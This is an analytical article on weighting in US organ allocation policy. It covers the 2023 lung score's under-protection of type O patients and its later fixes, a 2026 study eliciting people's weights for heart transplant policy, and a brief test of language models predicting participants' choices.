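In the three months after the score took effect, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O patients' share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent, although they made up about half of the waiting list. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 percent. Swanner also reports that type O patients had waited longer and were more urgently ill than others when they received a transplant.

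In 2021, the committee considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because official simulations showed type O patients getting transplants at a higher rate under every version of the new score, so extra points looked unfair to other patients. But the simulations had mistakenly let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, and many of the extra type O transplants could never have happened.

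The MIT team's analysis of 10,000 random sets of weights also found that more weight on biological disadvantages would widen the gaps between blood types, and the committee used it to justify keeping the blood type weight low. The analysis used a 2015 version of the simulator, which probably had the same fault, since the team had to correct it for blood type before using it again in 2023.

The scale gave type O patients too little protection, and a separate fault in the simulator kept the committee from noticing before the policy took effect. Correcting only the scale in 2021 might not have helped, because the faulty simulator would have shown type O patients even further ahead and given the committee a reason to cut their points.

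Outsiders had little chance of catching the error. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, describe the public version of the simulator as an outdated "black box", and have built a faster one whose parts researchers can replace separately. But the revealed preference analysis had put the value of an identical blood type at 50 points of medical priority, so a new score that replaced this preference with less than half a point out of 100 deserved a closer look.

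### The repair of September 2023

The committee kept the weight at 5 and changed the scale. It divided each blood type's share of incompatible donors by type O's share, so that type O scored at the top of the scale, and used a gentler curve for the other types. The board approved the change on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later.

Raising the weight on blood type would have been a clumsy solution, because type O, with a rating of 0.091, would have needed a weight of 55 out of 100 to get 5 points. The committee tested weights up to 20, which would have given type O 1.8 points. It found that changing the scale generally helped type O patients more than raising the weight did, without increasing deaths overall. It rejected a straight-line scale because the estimated median distance rose to 467 miles, compared with 409 for the curve it chose.

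After the repair, the type A patient in the earlier example would rank above the type O patient only if their expected survival were below about 140 days, instead of 235.

The change abandoned the principle that patients who lose the same share of donors should get the same points. A patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors still got 0.455 points, while a type O patient got 5. One possible defence is that type O patients also have to compete with patients of every other blood type for type O lungs, the only ones they can receive.

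In the first three months after the repair, OPTN counted 11.6 percent more transplants for type O patients. Lyden and colleagues compared about six months before the repair with about six months after it, adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. The transplant rate for type O rose by 29 percent, from 40 to 52 percent of the original type A rate, so a large gap remained.

They also estimated what would have happened if the repaired scale had applied from March 2023, with the same total number of transplants. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, and type A patients about 49 fewer. Total waiting-list deaths would have stayed at about 105, with roughly five fewer among type O patients and four more among type A. The case for the repair is therefore fairness between blood types rather than saving more lives.

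The score as a whole seems to have done better than the policy it replaced. A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found higher transplant rates and lower mortality on the waiting list, with no loss in short-term survival after transplants. It also found that type O patients were still at a disadvantage, that journeys were longer, and that more organs were going to patients out of order, which was a new problem.

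### More points for short distances in 2026

Weights have no effect when the people placing an organ skip the ranking. In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in this practice, called allocation out of sequence, and linked it to the 2023 lung policy. The Lung Transplantation Committee had been planning further help for type O patients, but OPTN's board told it to deal with compliance first.

On 20 November 2025 the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency amendment, which took effect on 7 May 2026. It raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and reduced every other weight in proportion. The board wanted to shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals at the top of each ranking, expecting that simpler logistics would make people more likely to follow the ranking. It did not argue that distance itself mattered more than before.

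The amendment also replaced the distance scale, which had a larger effect than the change in weight. The published formulas give these points:

| Distance from the donor (miles) | Points before | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.78 | 13.05 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

A patient 1,000 miles away used to score 1.25 points lower than an otherwise equal patient 400 miles away, and now scores 9 points lower. Raising the weight from 10 to 15 on the old curve would have widened the gap to only 1.9 points. Suppose the patient at 400 miles has the typical expected survival of 328 days. To get the same score, an otherwise equal patient at 1,000 miles used to have to be ill enough to have an expected survival of 257 days, and now has to be ill enough to have one of 98 days. The board's resolution gives the new percentage but does not describe the new curve, so anyone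 who read only the resolution would have greatly underestimated the change.

A study in the journal CHEST, which the trade magazine RT reported in 2026, modelled the amendment using 3,917 adult patients at 61 transplant centres. Of the patients ranked in the top ten under the previous score, 23.9 percent fell out of it. Patients with type O blood lost the most priority. The study also found that, after adjusting for distance, centres in the West already had access to about 30 percent fewer suitable donors than those in the Midwest, and that the amendment would widen such gaps.

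The 23.9 percent figure measures how much the ranking changed, not how many patients will die. Another patient took the place of each one who left the top ten, and any effective change to the weights would move some patients down. But a patient's rank matters a great deal because, as Alcorn noted, hospitals usually accept lungs within the first few offers.

The board's supporters had made their case before the study appeared. According to the OPTN (2025) meeting summary, out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had already fallen close to its level before the 2023 policy. Board members questioned whether this would last once hospitals no longer felt watched. They also wanted to resume work on similar scores for other organs. The committee's modelling suggested that the new scale would substantially shorten journeys and avoid most of the harm to type O patients and children, although short patients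 remained at risk. Waiting list deaths began to rise when the weight went above 15. The board promised to monitor the results more closely and make further adjustments if necessary.

These are reasons to act on compliance, but they do not show that the old weights caused the skipping. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the board published no clinical evidence for using its emergency procedure and allowed no public comment beforehand. It also says the committee voted unanimously against the change. According to the meeting summary, however, all the members were uncomfortable with changing the score at that time, but they voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that this was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting.

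OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the amended score is in use. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026, and the amendment will expire in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces it. OPTN plans to compare results across five periods, including August 2025 to early May 2026, when hospitals knew about the scrutiny but the weights had not yet changed. If skipping was already rare then, the board will have little reason to keep a weight it raised to prevent skipping.

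## Eliciting weights for heart transplant policy in 2026

US officials are considering a composite score for hearts like the one they adopted for lungs. In October 2026, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina published *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, which describes a different way to set the weights. They asked people to compare the results of whole transplant systems instead of the merits of individual patients. They learned each person's weights from the answers, averaged the weights and trained a policy to score well under the averaged weights.

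The study used six outcomes:

- years of life gained per donated heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for "biologically disadvantaged" patients, who have type O blood or antibodies that rule out many donors
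- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two imaginary systems, and the participant chose one or answered "too close to call". In one example, system B gained 0.7 more life years per heart than system A and had 692 fewer waiting list deaths a year. But it gave 55 fewer transplants a year to people from disadvantaged communities.

### How each answer narrows the weights

The method assumes an additive value model with straight-line value functions. The researchers proved that if people's preferences could take any form in which more is better, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome could grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

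Suppose only two outcomes matter: life years per heart (on a scale from 5 to 22) and waiting list survival (from 50 to 100 percent). Life years have weight w and survival has weight 1 − w. Before the first question, w could be anything from 0 to 1. The software builds two systems that would tie if w were 0.5, the middle of that range.

| System | Life years per heart | Waiting list survival | Total score |
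|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.9 (scores 0.7) | 75% (scores 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.2w |
| B | 13.5 (scores 0.5) | 85% (scores 0.7) | 0.7 − 0.2w |

Someone who prefers A must have a w above 0.5, so the software discards the lower half of the range. It might next offer a choice between 1.7 more life years per heart and 15 more percentage points of survival, which tie when w is 0.75. If the person chooses survival, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75 after two answers. That range means the person values an extra year of life per heart at between 2.9 and 8.8 percentage points of survival.

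With six objectives, each answer cuts away part of a five-dimensional space of possible weights. The software makes each cut through a central point, in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. This usually works quickly, but it can stall, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need. After at most 30 questions, the software therefore moves to a second stage, called sieving:

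1. It lists millions of imaginary systems, chosen so that the squares of each system's six scores add up to 1. A person's favorite among such systems has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding the favorite reveals the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two objectives, for example, the favorite would score 0.83 and 0.55.
2. It discards every system that cannot be the favorite, given the earlier answers.
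3. It draws a small random sample of the remaining systems, and the person ranks them by comparing two at a time.
4. It works out which other systems must be worse than the top one in the sample. On average, this removes at least half of the remaining systems without further questions.
5. It repeats the last two steps until only a few systems remain, then asks the person to find the best.

Sieving limits the expected number of questions and guarantees weights close to the true ones, but only if the person has fixed linear weights and answers without mistakes. In simulations with random mistakes, the two-stage method had 30 percent less error than another method that needed about as many questions.

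### What the participants valued

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study. They answered about 40 questions each, though the number ranged from 17 to 74. Their average weights were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waiting list survival, 0.12 for transplants within a year, 0.10 for biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for disadvantaged communities and 0.04 for distance.

At the average weights, preventing one death on the waiting list counts as much as gaining about 18 years of life through transplants. This estimate uses the yearly totals shown to participants, which imply about 3,500 donated hearts a year and about 50 deaths for each percentage point of waiting list survival.

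Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, and their learned weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers. Leaving out the "too close to call" answers raised this to 80 percent. Zilberstein and colleagues did not report how well equal weights would have predicted the same answers. If equal weights had reached 75 percent, the 40 questions would have added very little. An older study with 70 participants, *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, found that equal weights predicted people's choices clearly worse than the other methods it tested, which all did about equally well. That gives some reason to think the heart study's questions were worth asking.

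### What the weights added to a simple rule

The researchers trained their policy on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. They compared it with the current policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers, and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years. The hindsight optimum in the last column comes from a program that was given the full list of arriving donors and patients in advance.

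| Result | Current policy | Life years only | Optimized policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
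| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score at the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight optimum | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The percentages in the last row depend on where each scale starts. Every policy gets about 0.21 of its score from waiting list survival, because that scale starts at 50 percent. If it started at 87 percent and every exchange rate stayed the same, the percentages in the last row would be about 39, 86 and 90. The starting points don't affect how much of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum each alternative closes. The simple rule closes 77 percent of that gap and the optimized policy closes 84 percent.

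Most of the improvement therefore required no elicited weights. The simple rule does well because the policies differ far more on life years than on anything else the participants valued highly. The difference in life years between the current policy and the simple rule changes the score by 0.124. Survival had the second-largest weight, but it varied by only 0.3 points on a 50-point scale, which changes the score by less than 0.002.

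The optimized policy beats the simple rule by only 0.011. At the yearly totals shown to participants, that margin represents about 54 more transplants for people from disadvantaged communities and 83 more for biologically disadvantaged patients, with some people in both groups, and a loss of about 385 years of life.

Choosing between these two policies doesn't require precise weights either. By the published figures, the optimized policy scores higher for anyone who gives the two disadvantaged groups a combined weight of more than about 0.11, and the participants' average was 0.19. Different weights could still have produced a different optimized policy. The researchers could have tested this by training policies on equal weights and on individual participants' weights.

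The gains in life years are also less certain than they appear in the table. The simple rule and the optimized policy both choose patients partly by predicted life years, and the simulation also uses predictions to score the results. If the predictions are too high for some patients, the simulation will count the excess as a gain.

### When rough weights are good enough

Psychologists have long known that many sets of weights can give nearly the same result. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described an attempt to predict professors' later ratings of graduate students from their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Equal weights gave predictions that correlated 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for statistically fitted weights on new data and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements. Random weights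 did about as well as the fitted ones, as long as they counted better grades and scores in a student's favor.

Near the best weights, small changes to the weights make little difference to the result. Dawes credited von Winterfeldt and Edwards with the name for this pattern, a "flat maximum".

The finding depends on how the objectives are related. Students with good grades also tend to have good test scores, so most weightings favor the same people. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, pointed out that different weightings tend to favor different options on a Pareto front, where the objectives conflict. He considered a front shaped like a quarter circle and a person whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights would account for only 12.4 percent of the variation in how that person values the options.

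On the same front, the option chosen with equal weights would still achieve 89 percent of the person's best possible score. But that option scores 0.71 on both objectives, while the person's favorite scores 0.95 on one and 0.32 on the other. If the two objectives are the welfare of two groups of patients, a small loss in total score can therefore hide a large change in who benefits.

In *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, Newman (1976) applied three weighting schemes to data on cars from a California automobile club. Which car ranked first depended on the scheme.

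Dawes supported equal weights with the case of the Denver police, who were choosing a new bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers could not agree how to weight a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers weighted these three factors equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all of them. Any positive weights would have favored that bullet over the existing one. But eight bullets were on the Pareto front, and the equal weights affected the choice among those.

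In the heart study, the optimized policy beats the current one on everything except distance, so it is the better choice under most reasonable weights. The weights matter more in choosing among possible replacements.

### Whose weights they are

The 26 participants were a narrow group. Fourteen had doctorates, 15 lived in the northeastern United States, and the published table lists nobody as Black. The table also doesn't record whether any were transplant patients, donors' relatives or doctors. The researchers note that the study had about as many participants as the country has large heart transplant centres, but the participants did not represent those centres. The results show that the method can work with real people, but they do not give officials a mandate to use these weights.

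Another 22 people quit after answering about eight questions on average, and the researchers dropped them from the study. They may have been bored or disliked trading deaths against miles. If their average weight for life years would have been 0.20, the average for all 48 people would have been 0.29 instead of 0.37. The researchers could have kept their partial answers, since even eight answers rule out many possible weights.

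Averaging also hid wide disagreement. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights cannot be negative, so most people must have given these patients little weight and a few gave them a lot. For example, a group in which 23 people chose 0.045 and three chose 0.55 would produce about these figures. Nobody in that group would have chosen the average weight, and removing the three people would cut it by more than half.

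Zilberstein and colleagues defend the average because it maximizes the sum of everyone's utility. It does so once everyone's weights are on a common scale, but the choice of scale affects how much each person counts. Suppose one person puts all the weight on life years and another splits it equally between life years and survival. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average weight on life years is 0.75. In their appendix, Zilberstein and colleagues instead scale each person's weights so that their squares sum to 1 before averaging, which would give life years about 0.71 of the total. This second method gives more influence to people who spread their weights evenly, and they give no ethical reason for that.

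Participants compared imaginary systems with waiting list survival rates as far apart as 53.5 and 67.4 percent, whereas the simulated policies all had rates between 87.3 and 87.6 percent. This is a problem because someone might care a lot about the first difference but value each point less near the top of the scale, and a straight-line value function cannot represent that. Current policy also gains 4.53 life years per heart in the simulation, which is below the bottom of the scale participants saw.

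The researchers used imaginary systems so that the weights would still apply if donor numbers or medical practice changed. But before using the weights, officials should show participants the simulated results of the actual policies and ask whether they agree with the ranking.

### Asking only enough to choose a policy

Other researchers start with a list of policies and ask only the questions needed to choose among them. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) designed such a method for officials who allocate housing in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people were homeless there on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available in a year. Officials compare pairs of allocation policies that the software generates from past data. The software then recommends the policy with the best worst-case score, or the smallest worst-case regret,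 across all the weights consistent with their answers.

The software chooses the questions that will most improve its recommendation, even if others would reveal more about the weights. Vayanos and colleagues note that surveys of this kind usually have about ten questions, to avoid tiring people. The heart study asked four times as many and lost almost half of its participants.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tested the method on people recruited online, who compared policies for prioritizing COVID-19 patients. The software allowed for limited inconsistency in their answers.

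*Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020), published in Management Science in 2026, presents a related method for choosing kidney policies. Its software picks which simulated policies to ask about, then recommends one from the full list. Finding the best questions can take a lot of computing. *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization* (2026) concludes that the problem is harder than choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome without asking any questions.

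Officials could choose between the simple rule and the optimized heart policy by asking people whether the extra transplants to disadvantaged patients are worth giving up 385 years of life. People would be judging a real choice, so their answer would be easier to defend than a weight inferred from judgments about imaginary systems. But a fixed list of policies may leave out the best one, whereas general weights let an optimizer search for it. Officials could combine the methods by optimizing for several participants' weights and then asking people to compare the resulting policies.

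### Language models as estimators of people's weights

Language models might reduce the number of questions by predicting a person's answers. Zilberstein and colleagues tested this with the 13 participants who had explained at least one answer in writing. They gave the models each person's earlier answers and explanations and had them predict the person's ten final answers. In another version, they also gave the models the person's learned weights.

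| Model | Answers and explanations only | With the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% |

For the same people, the linear weights alone predicted 82.3 percent of the answers. A method that used the linear weights for clear choices and a language model for close ones predicted at most 77.7 percent. The explanations therefore didn't help these models find preferences that the linear weights had missed. But there were only 130 answers to predict, and the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is four answers, so a stronger model could easily change the result.

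Other systems ask a language model to propose weights before the person has compared anything. In *CritLens* (2026), a user describes a decision, such as choosing printers for a remote team. The model lists criteria and compares them in pairs on the scale from the analytic hierarchy process, and the software calculates starting weights for the user to review. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) also combines this process with language models. The model's comparisons can be consistent with each other and still not match what the user wants. Language models also have biases, such as favoring an option because of its position in the question.

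High accuracy in such systems can mean that the model has learned to copy experts. *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) found that language models matched reference answers about 60 percent of the time across three applications, and about 95 percent after further training. Such a model could save experts work, but it would also reproduce their value judgements.

Proposed weights can also anchor the people who review them, as starting levels seem to have done in the apartment experiment. A transplant committee using a language model could ask participants several questions before showing them the model's proposed weights, then publish both sets.
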